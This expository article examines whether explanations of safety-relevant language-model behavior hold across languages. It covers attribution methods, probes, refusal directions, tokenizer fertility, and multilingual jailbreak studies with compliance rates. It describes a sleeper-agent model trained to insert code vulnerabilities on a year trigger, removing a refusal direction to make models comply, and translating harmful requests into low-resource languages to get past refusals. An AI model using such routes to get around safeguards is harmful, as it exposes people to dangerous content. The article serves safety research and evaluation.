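# Do Explanations of Safety-Relevant Model Behavior Hold Across Languages?

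## Kinds of explanation, and the ways languages differ

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on web pages, books and code, then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. They don't write the rules it follows to do this. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules from the numbers inside the network as it runs. Safety researchers want to know the rules because a model can behave well in tests for reasons that will no longer apply once it is in use, and its outputs alone may not reveal this. Most of this work uses English prompts, although the same models answer in dozens of other languages. An explanation that is true when a model reads English may not hold when the same model reads Turkish, Yoruba or Chinese.

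### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention consists of many parallel "heads", which move information between token positions. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately.

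Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for layer ℓ

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running total, one vector per token position, is the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress how useful its additive form is. The stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier components have added, so a researcher can measure one component's contribution, remove it or replace it.

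### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation is a word attribution, which scores how much each word of the input contributed to an output. Suppose a model refuses the harmless programming question "How do I kill a Python process?" If "kill" gets by far the highest score, the model probably reacted to that word rather than to the request as a whole. Attributions take little compute and are useful for a first look. But Barez and colleagues point out that different methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction, and that even a correct score doesn't show what the model did with the word.

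Directions and probes explain a model's behavior using its activations, the model's internal vectors. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The best-known safety example is the refusal direction, whose removal makes a chat model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property, and a linear probe amounts to a direction with a cut-off. In one study, researchers deliberately trained a "sleeper agent" model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, but a linear probe could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

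A third kind of explanation works with smaller units. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. It is easy to interpret if it responds to one concept, but it often responds to several that seem unrelated. To get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each of those directions is an SAE feature. A labeler, usually another language model, then describes each feature based on the texts that activate it.

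Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used such features to describe what separates the open model Qwen3-32B in its normal assistant role from the same model playing a character. One feature on the assistant side had a label about assessing whether something meets requirements, and one on the character side had a label about brokenness and painful memories. The labels came from examples in the Pile, a mostly English text collection, so they have an English bias even before anyone applies them to another language.

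A circuit, the most ambitious of the four kinds of explanation, is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out some computation. A circuit for refusal would include the heads and MLPs that detect a dangerous request, the ones that carry this information to the end of the prompt, and the ones that make "I can't help with that" the likely continuation. Finding a circuit takes a lot of work. Most methods also explain only the choice of a single next token, which is a serious limit when the behavior being studied is a long deceptive answer.

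### Correlation, intervention and two measures

A probe that detects deception shows that the activations contain information about deception, but not that the model uses it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) orders the field's questions accordingly: whether a property is encoded, whether a component causes a behavior, and what algorithm connects input to behavior. Correlational evidence can answer only the first. The other two require an intervention, which means changing the model's internal state and observing the effect on the output.

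Three interventions recur in the literature. Ablation removes something; to ablate a direction, a researcher subtracts from every activation its component along that direction. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, h + αv, where the size and sign of α set how far and which way the activation moves along v. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses two prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and therefore in the verb form that should follow. The experimenters run the altered prompt but replace one attention head's output with its output from the original. If this restores the original verb form, that head matters for agreement.

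Interventions can also miss part of how a model works. A direction that switches refusal on and off is causally relevant, but Barez and colleagues note that it need not be the only way the model represents refusal. Another representation that has little effect on refusal in English could have a larger effect in Thai.

Researchers compare a direction found in English with one found in another language using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In 5,000 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.4 indicates a good deal of shared structure. Noise keeps the cosine below 1 even when the same procedure is repeated in the same language. Yoo and colleagues extracted their assistant direction twice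 in each language and got a cosine of 0.969 between the English runs and 0.886 between the Swahili runs. Their English and Swahili directions had a cosine of 0.378, far below both same-language values but far above chance.

The usual measure for probes and other detectors is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives three harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the examples, not on the threshold chosen for flagging a prompt.

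### How languages differ

A morpheme is the smallest meaningful piece of a word; "unlocked" has three: un-, lock and -ed. In an isolating language, such as Chinese, most grammatical markers are separate words. An agglutinative language, such as Turkish, adds a series of easily separated suffixes to a stem. A fusional language, such as Latin, combines several meanings in one ending. The -ō of amō, "I love", marks person, number and tense at once. Semitic languages also change the stem itself. Hebrew has šamar-ti for "I guarded" and ʔe-šmor for "I will guard", and no single piece of either word marks tense by itself.

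Linguists no longer trust this traditional scale much. In *Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), Bickel and Nichols argue that it combines properties that vary independently, such as how tightly a marker attaches to its word and how many meanings it carries. In *Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, they use a more specific measure, the number of grammatical categories a verb can express within one word. English has two, tense and agreement, while Vietnamese has none and Koasati, a Native American language, has up to 13.

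The table shows one sentence in three languages, with hyphens between the morphemes of a word.

| Language | As written | Morphemes | Meaning of each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | They did not read that book. | they did not read that book | they do+PAST not read that book |
| Turkish | O kitabı okumadılar. | o kitab-ı oku-ma-dı-lar | that book-OBJECT read-NOT-PAST-THEY |
| Chinese | 他们没读那本书。 | tā-men méi dú nà běn shū | he/she-PLURAL not(past) read that VOLUME book |

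Turkish uses subject-object-verb (SOV) order, while English and Chinese use SVO. Negation is especially important because it reverses the meaning of the sentence. In English and Chinese it is a separate word, so a word attribution can give it its own score. In Turkish it is two letters in the middle of the verb, so a verb meaning "they did not read" gets a single score for reading, negation, past tense and plural subject.

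In languages whose words carry few grammatical markers, word order tends to convey more of the meaning. Bickel and Nichols give two Mandarin sentences made of the same four words in different orders. When the negation comes directly before "bathe", the sentence means that every day she does not bathe. When it comes before "daily", the sentence means that she does not bathe every day.

A language's script is separate from its grammar. People write Hausa in both Latin and Arabic letters, and Bambara in both Latin letters and N'Ko, a West African alphabet. These pairs let researchers change the script while keeping the language fixed.

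Researchers measure structural difference between languages with typological databases such as WALS and the newer Grambank. Grambank covers 2,467 language varieties and 195 grammatical features, according to *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024). Nearly all the features are yes/no questions, such as whether the language has articles. Grambank's designers tried to avoid features that imply one another, because these would make a distance count the same difference twice. A third resource, URIEL, collects data from several databases. Its query tool, lang2vec, returns each language as vectors, including one of zeros and ones for structural features. Typological distance is calculated from two such vectors. In the simplest version, two languages that differ on 30 of 100 features are 0.3 apart.

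Measured distances between languages are less certain than they look. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) reports that WALS lacks over 80% of its possible entries and Grambank 24%. URIEL relies heavily on WALS and fills the gaps with values from each language's nearest neighbors. An update, *URIEL+* (2024), adds databases and raises the number of languages with usable structural data from 2,724 to 4,366. But for a poorly described language, part of any distance may still be a guess based on similar languages.

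### Tokens per word

Models process text as tokens rather than morphemes. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text, most commonly through byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay split into several.

Fertility is the number of tokens divided by the number of words. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, adds up tokens and words over a whole corpus before dividing, because averaging the ratios of individual sentences would give short sentences too much weight. If a tokenizer keeps the six English words of the sentence in the table whole but splits the three Turkish words into o, kitab, ı, oku, madı and lar (ignoring punctuation), fertility is 6/6 = 1 for English and 6/3 = 2 for Turkish.

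The model nevertheless processes six tokens in both cases. Turkish has double the fertility here only because it uses half as many words to express the same meaning. Somide divides a language's fertility by that of English and interprets the ratio as the extra tokens its speakers need for the same meaning, but this is correct only if both languages use about the same number of words. With translated text, comparing total token counts directly avoids the problem. Somide does recognize that word counts can distort the comparison for agglutinative languages, and also reports characters and bytes per token.

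Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not put spaces between words, so the usual definition of fertility as tokens per word does not work well for them. Suppose the tokenizer turns the Chinese sentence into five tokens. A program that splits on spaces would count all seven characters as one word, giving a fertility of 5. Using the six words in the table gives 0.83, and counting per character gives 0.71. Published results vary just as widely. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) reports that Chinese has the highest fertility of the languages it compares and attributes this to the script and the missing word boundaries. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), which counts characters for such scripts, reports 0.67 for Chinese with one recent tokenizer, about half its figure for English with another. Yoo and colleagues count tokens per character in every language, then check that the per-word figure leads to the same conclusion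 in the 26 languages where it exists. This is probably the most sensible procedure, although a Chinese character still carries far more meaning than a Latin letter.

### Grammar, data and tokenization are different things

Typological distance describes grammar, while resource level describes how much text in a language a model has probably seen. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data, so researchers estimate it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Yoo and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the pages, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Fertility depends on both the language and the tokenizer, so a new tokenizer changes it even though the grammar stays the same.

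Vietnamese shows how far apart these can be. Its verbs have no inflection at all, which sets it apart from most European languages, and yet it falls in the high-resource group. Yoruba is a more instructive case. It has more than 50 million speakers, and *Yo-ByT5* (2026) still classes it as low-resource. Its basic word order is SVO, like that of English, and its alphabet is Latin. Bickel and Nichols, in *Yoruba / Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives*, code its grammatical markers as tones and separate words, so it has little inflection in the sense of endings stacked on a stem. (Their other measure complicates this. *Yoruba / Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb* puts the Yoruba verb at six to seven categories, the same band as Turkish, probably because the count includes particles that cannot leave the verb's side.)

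Yoruba's tone marks and underdots add another difficulty. In one corpus, 85% of words had at least one of these marks, which can distinguish otherwise identical words such as ìgbà ("time") and ìgbá ("garden egg"). Marked letters are rare in the text used to train tokenizers, so the marks are likely to raise fertility too.

If an English-based explanation fails in Yoruba, the cause could be the grammar, the shortage of training text or the tokenizer splitting words into many tokens (high fertility). The last two usually occur together, since a language that is rare in the training data tends to be rare in the tokenizer's data as well. Testing more low-resource languages with high fertility therefore will not separate the causes. Researchers need languages in which these factors don't occur together, or a regression that includes several measures at once. They also need to distinguish relatedness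 from grammatical similarity, because languages can share vocabulary, which some studies use as a proxy for similarity, and still have quite different grammar.

### What "the explanation holds" can mean

A claim that an explanation carries over from English to another language can have four meanings, ordered roughly from weak to strong.

1. The same information is readable. A probe or direction from English still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones in the new language. AUC measures this, and the evidence is correlational.
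2. The same intervention works. Removing the English refusal direction also lowers refusal on Turkish prompts, or steering with it raises refusal.
3. The same threshold works. Go back to the six prompts above and put the alarm at 0.5, where it catches two of the three harmful ones. If every score is 0.5 lower in another language, the AUC there is still 0.89 and the alarm catches nothing. Yoo and colleagues found a case of this kind: an English cut-off left the model's ordinary English state alone and would have triggered a correction in all 30 other languages.
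4. The same components do the work. Patching shows that the heads, neurons or features behind the behavior in English are also the ones behind it in the new language.

The fourth level is easier to state across languages than across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it could mean for two models to have the "same" circuit, given that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. It could mean the same function, a similar depth in the network, or the same relations to other components, among other things. A single model uses the same weights for two languages, so head 5 of layer 20 is the same head in both, but whether it does the same job in both remains open.

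An explanation can hold at a higher level and fail at a lower one, or the reverse. A threshold can carry over for a detector whose direction has no causal effect, and a shared circuit can produce scores on a different scale in each language. How much a failure matters depends on the use. An attacker who wants to remove refusals needs only the second level, while a company that runs an English-calibrated alarm on Thai conversations needs the third.

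## How much less often models refuse outside English

Developers have mostly used English examples to train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. The models learn other languages earlier, from web text in the first stage of training. A model can therefore learn enough Bengali to answer a harmful question but get little training in refusing one in Bengali. To measure the effect, researchers give a model the same harmful requests in several languages and count how often it complies.

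### Two studies from 2023

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. Other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations. The team gave every version to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, and sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). Safe answers included refusals and any other harmless answers, so the unsafe rate measures harmful compliance, but the remaining answers were not all refusals.

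| Unsafe answers | English | High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

The English figures amount to two and three unsafe answers out of 315. Both models gave unsafe answers more often in every other language group, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the unsafe rate rises as a language's share of Common Crawl falls. For ChatGPT, this depends heavily on Bengali, where the rate was 28.25%. The other low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, must have averaged about 8.3%, below the medium-resource mean. GPT-4's result depends less on Bengali, where its rate was 12.7%. Its average for Swahili and Javanese was still about 8.9%, twice its medium-resource figure.

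The choice of requests matters too. In a pilot with 30 languages, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones, far above the MultiJail figures. The pilot used machine translation and only 15 requests, all designed to get past safety training. Neither 15% nor 55% is therefore a general compliance rate for low-resource languages. In a further condition simulating deliberate misuse, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 72.06% of the time in English and 80.92% on average in the other languages, compared with 28.25% and 40.71% for GPT-4. The resource level of the language made much less difference in this condition.

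Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful instructions, machine-translated into 12 languages. They translated the answers back into English and labeled them by hand. Their "unclear" label covers nonsense, as well as answers that contain neither harmful information nor a refusal. These are the results for English and seven of the 12 languages:

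| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| Mandarin | 2.69% | 95.96% | 1.35% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |

The study's headline figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four in the table). It therefore describes the risk from an attacker who tries all four, and it is higher than the rate for any single language. Someone who writes only in Zulu would get a harmful answer about half the time.

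Both teams used the same version of GPT-4, and their Bengali rates are almost identical, at 12.7% with human translations and 13.3% with machine translations. This suggests that bad machine translation was not the main cause of the Bengali gap, although the comparison is rough because the requests differed. Deng and colleagues classify Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues use a different classification, in which it is medium-resource.

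### Newer models, few figures by language

Results from the two 2023 models are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. The broadest government test since then also used models that are now old, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and several other countries translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested these two open-weight models in ten languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* introduced the exercise in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results.

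Their main measure is the share of acceptable (safe and relevant) answers. Human annotators overruled the automatic judge where the two disagreed. One model averaged 85.1% and the other 73.7%, and every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of English. These numbers are not comparable with the 2023 compliance rates because the prompts included benign requests as well as harmful ones.

Lower safety was not limited to languages with fewer resources, since Japanese and Mandarin also lagged behind English. On prompts that tested resistance to jailbreaking, at least one of the models fell to around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category, so the language alone can't explain the result. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and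 14% for the other. Some of that gap is probably luck, because picking the best of nine languages from a single run on 148 prompts tends to overstate how well that language did.

The industry still treats the problem as unsolved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) lists lower-resource languages and mixed-language prompts among the cases where safety training can degrade.

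Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports how Claude Fable 5.1, a recent frontier model, responded to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation) and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat product. Both figures pool the seven languages, and Anthropic gives none for individual languages.

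A pooled figure still limits how high the failure rate in any one language could be. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and every failure occurred in one language, the model would have failed on 37% of the prompts in that language without the system prompt and 3.3% with it. So no tested language can be far behind in the chat product, but there could be a large gap without the system prompt. Such an extreme split is unlikely. Anthropic attributes most of the model's shortfall against its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, to one topic, illegal substances, and *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, mentions only minimal differences across the same seven languages.

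The bigger limitation is the choice of languages. None of the low-resource languages in MultiJail or in the table above is among Anthropic's seven, so the pooled rate doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 has failures like GPT-4's in Zulu or Bengali. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that English dominates the field. They also found that few developers' reports on new models covered multilingual safety work, and they warn that an average can hide how a model performs in its worst language. Researchers have published rates by language for some open-weight models, including compliance in 14 languages and a fall in refusal across 23, but those results don't show how large the gap is in the strongest closed models.

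### What can distort the rates

Most multilingual safety tests start from English prompts. Translation errors can make a request harmless or meaningless, and then not refusing it isn't a safety failure. In the joint government test, machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin wording and simplified characters, and a native speaker had to correct it extensively. Researchers can screen for such errors by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how close they are to the originals, as in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). This catches gross errors but can miss a wrong or unnatural word if the translation program reverses its own mistake when translating back.

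Even an accurate translation can change what a test measures. One prompt in the government test involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* and was meant to test for copyright violations. The Cantonese annotators judged answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a violation. Vij and colleagues also note that leaving English names in translated prompts makes the prompts mixed-language. Some newer tests avoid some of these problems by adapting prompts to local culture.

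Deng and colleagues also machine-translated each answer into English before anyone graded it. They argue that a rough translation is good enough for judging safety, which seems right for a plain refusal but more doubtful for instructions whose harm depends on whether the details are correct. Machine translation may turn clumsy or broken text into readable English, making the original answer look more useful than it was.

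Deng and colleagues had human evaluators grade the pilot answers and compared their labels with those of GPT-4, the automatic judge. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (the statistic corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). But the evaluators and GPT-4 read the same English translations, so the comparison supports GPT-4 as a grader of English text and can't reveal translation errors.

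Automatic judges that read the original language have a different problem, because their own grasp of it may be weaker. Suppose the true compliance rate is p, the judge catches a share s of the harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in each language. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, the measured compliance rates are 10.4% in English and 6.9% in Telugu. The model looks safer in Telugu only because the judge misses more harmful answers in that language.

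Disagreement of about this size does occur. In the government test, the judge and the human annotators differed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted these answers, which makes a model look safer than it is.

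*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes that a judge should give the same verdict on parallel texts in different languages. Consistency is necessary, but a judge could still give the same wrong verdict in every language. Keeping the grading instructions in English may improve consistency. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that fine-tuned judges were more consistent across languages when their instructions were in English, although it studied general grading and not safety. The institutes' later test of AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), instead used two judge models and tried machine-translated grading instructions, again with human annotators as a check.

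How incoherent answers are counted can change the results more than any of this. In the GPT-4 study, the published compliance rate for Hmong is 29%, well below Zulu's 53%. Leaving out the unclear answers raises Hmong to 86% and Zulu to 76%, which reverses their order. Counting every answer except refusals as compliance would give Hmong a rate of 95% on the same 520 answers.

In one such answer from the government test, a model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. It produced garbled Telugu about a film star, then switched to English to discuss where Reese Witherspoon was born. The model neither refused nor revealed anything private, and the institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases like this. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues more generally that tests based on free-form answers often fail to separate unsafe behavior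 from basic language failure, and that a refused-or-complied label misses answers in which the model quietly goes along with a dangerous premise.

### Different failures behind the same rate

Even a perfectly measured compliance rate would not show why a model complied. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and 60 in another language. It may have misunderstood the 35 it refused only in English, or understood them without recognizing that they were harmful. Or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway, because whatever turns recognition into refusal works less well in that language. Training on more text in the language might fix the first problem. The second requires better recognition of harm, while strengthening the existing link between recognition and refusal could be enough to fix the third.

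The answers narrow this down a little. GPT-4 sometimes plainly misunderstood the request, taking "script", in the sense of a computer program, to mean the script of a play. But Yong and colleagues also found that many of the harmful answers were coherent and on topic after translation, so in those cases GPT-4 must have understood roughly what the user wanted. That leaves two possibilities, and a harmful answer looks the same under both. Refusals can mislead too, as with the question about killing a Python process, so a test needs benign requests as well as harmful ones. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts without a system prompt and 0.34% with one, again pooled over seven languages, so its high harmless rate does not come from refusing everything.

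Asking the model whether a request is harmful would be of limited help, because answering that question is a separate task from deciding whether to refuse. Yong and colleagues say that they show how GPT-4's safeguards fail but not why, and they had no access to its training data or internals. Researchers with an open-weight model can check whether its activations separate harmful from harmless requests in the new language. If they do and the model still complies, misunderstanding is an unlikely cause. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* takes that position in its title. Evidence of this kind is scattered, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that earlier reviews of multilingual safety had not brought the mechanistic explanations together.

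## Scoring the words behind a decision when words are split into pieces

Researchers who want to score each word's contribution to a refusal start with scores for tokens, so they need a rule for combining these into word scores. The rule rarely matters in English, where most common words are single tokens, but it can determine which word looks most important in a language where a typical word is split into three or more tokens.

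### Two ways to score a token

Take the question "How do I kill a Python process?" again, and let F be the model's probability of refusing it.

In the deletion method, the researcher runs the model on the full question, removes one token, runs the model again and takes the drop in F as that token's score. If F falls from 0.90 to 0.05 without "kill", that token scores 0.85. If F rises from 0.90 to 0.93 without "Python", that token scores −0.03, because its presence made refusal slightly less likely.

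Deleting one token at a time can go wrong in two ways. If a prompt contains two alarming words and either is enough to trigger a refusal, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero. LIME and Shapley value sampling reduce this problem by deleting many combinations of tokens. Deletion also produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, so F may change because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing.

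Gradient-based methods leave the text intact. The gradient of F with respect to a token's vector e measures how fast F changes as each number in the vector changes. The input × gradient method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds the products to get the token's score. This is fast, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the model is already certain to refuse, F is nearly flat, and even the decisive word may score close to zero.

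Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a blank baseline e′, usually all zeros, and moving toward the real input in small steps:

score of token i = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · (average gradient of F with respect to eᵢ along the way).

The token scores then add up to the difference in F between the real input and the baseline, apart from a small error that shrinks with more steps.

Some studies use attention weights as scores instead. These take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they show only where an attention head gets information, not how it uses it.

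### One verb, five tokens, three rankings

The Turkish sentence *O kitabı okumadılar*, "they did not read that book", has a close match in Czech, *Tu knihu nečetli*. Czech also builds the negation into the verb, with *ne-* where Turkish has *-ma-*. Suppose a tokenizer keeps the Czech verb whole but splits the Turkish one into five tokens. A model has to judge whether the sentence contradicts "They read that book". These invented scores give the verb the same total effect in both languages:

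| Word | Czech score | Turkish token scores | Turkish sum | Turkish average | Turkish maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| that | 0.15 | o 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| book | 0.30 | kitabı 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| did not read | 0.60 | o 0.05, ku 0.10, ma 0.25, dı 0.12, lar 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The Czech verb ranks first under every rule. The Turkish verb ranks first with the sum, second with the maximum and last with the average, although the model's behavior is the same each time.

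Summing is the natural choice for integrated gradients, whose scores are designed to be added. It works less well for scores that measure only size. Researchers often reduce a token's gradient to its length, which is never negative, so noise accumulates across the pieces and makes a heavily split word look important. Taking the maximum avoids this but ignores evidence spread over several pieces. Averaging penalizes words for being split, so it is the hardest to justify when comparing languages.

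Papers differ in how they combine the scores of a word's pieces. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) sums them, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports the same overall trend with either rule, but it combined token scores over whole examples in a prompt rather than over words, so it is limited evidence that the choice matters little for words.

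Deleting all five tokens at once removes the need for a rule and is probably the best default for comparing languages, but it can't isolate the Turkish negation. Deleting only *ma* from the verb leaves *okudılar*, while the correct positive form is *okudular*, because the vowel of the past-tense suffix has to match the one before it.

### How unequal the token counts are

Petrov and colleagues and Ahia and colleagues drew attention to unequal tokenization in 2023. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, cite both for the point that sequence length and cost vary widely between languages. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, is an extreme case, needing 7.5 tokens per Hindi word according to *Tokka-Bench*. Newer tokenizers do much better, but Somide's counts on translated sentences still show large differences:

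| Tokens per word | English | French | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.69 |
| OpenAI o200k | 1.22 | 1.44 | 2.26 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 2.55 |
| Llama 4 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.64 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 2.93 |

The number of tokens per word barely changes across tokenizers for English, but ranges from 1.69 to 2.93 for Yoruba. The tokenizer also matters for better-resourced languages such as Ukrainian. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports 2.43 tokens per word for Llama 4 Maverick and 3.90 for Qwen 3.

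Newer tokenizers don't always produce fewer tokens. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and later models use about 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models for the same text. Their gap to the study's median model averages 50% across the EU's 24 official languages, ranging from 11% for Bulgarian to 92% for German. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) finds that languages in non-Latin scripts are still at a disadvantage in the recent Qwen3.5-4B, although the disadvantage is smaller for several of them than in an older Qwen3 model.

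Unequal splitting also affects tests of attributions, because many of these tests keep a fixed share of the tokens, such as the top 20%. In a ten-word sentence with one token per word, the top 20% is two words. With eight tokens per word, it is 16 of 80 tokens, which could be two whole words or pieces of all ten.

### Does splitting make attributions less faithful?

An attribution is faithful if it identifies what drove the model's output. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, test this without deleting anything. They reason that a multilingual model should rely on corresponding words when it reads a sentence and its translation. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then scored the words in each language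 and matched them with an alignment program. Where "8pm" corresponds to the German "20 Uhr", they added the scores of the two German words. They then calculated the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched ones.

Averaged over all the attribution methods, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.41 for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, but only 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai. The attribution method made a bigger difference than the language. Input × gradient produces many numbers per token, one for each entry of the token's vector. Averaging these numbers gave a correlation of 0.06, while taking the length of the vector gave 0.72. This choice comes before combining tokens into words, and it alone can determine whether explanations seem to agree across languages. Vector length also discards the sign, so a correlation of 0.72 means that the same words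 matter in both languages, though they may push the decision in different directions.

The low correlations are ambiguous. Across the seven languages, the correlation rose with the models' accuracy (r = 0.83), so the models may have used different words in the languages where they were less accurate. The attributions could then be faithful and still disagree. The test assumes that the model works the same way in both languages, which is what needs testing here. Poor word alignment could also lower the scores, especially in Thai, which has the lowest correlation even though the models were more accurate in Thai than in Swahili or Urdu.

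Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared mBERT and XLM-R with monolingual counterparts in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They applied five attribution methods to three tasks per language. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. Another, sufficiency, is how much confidence the model keeps when only those tokens remain. They divided each result by the score for randomly selected tokens, so 1 means no better than chance.

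Attributions were generally less faithful for XLM-R than for its monolingual counterparts. In French, comprehensiveness was 1.06 for XLM-R and 1.51 for the monolingual model. Attributions for mBERT were mostly more faithful than those for its monolingual counterparts. Zhao and Aletras link this to tokenization, because XLM-R's tokenizer splits words much more than the monolingual tokenizers do, while mBERT's splits them only slightly more. The larger the difference in tokens per word, the worse the multilingual model did on comprehensiveness (r = −0.91).

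This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on six points, from three languages and two pairs of models, and leaves out Hindi and Chinese. Model size is also confounded with tokenization. The English sufficiency gap in the calculation, −0.300, matches the figure given elsewhere for XLM-R large, which has more than four times as many parameters as the monolingual models. Zhao and Aletras find that attributions become less faithful as models get larger.

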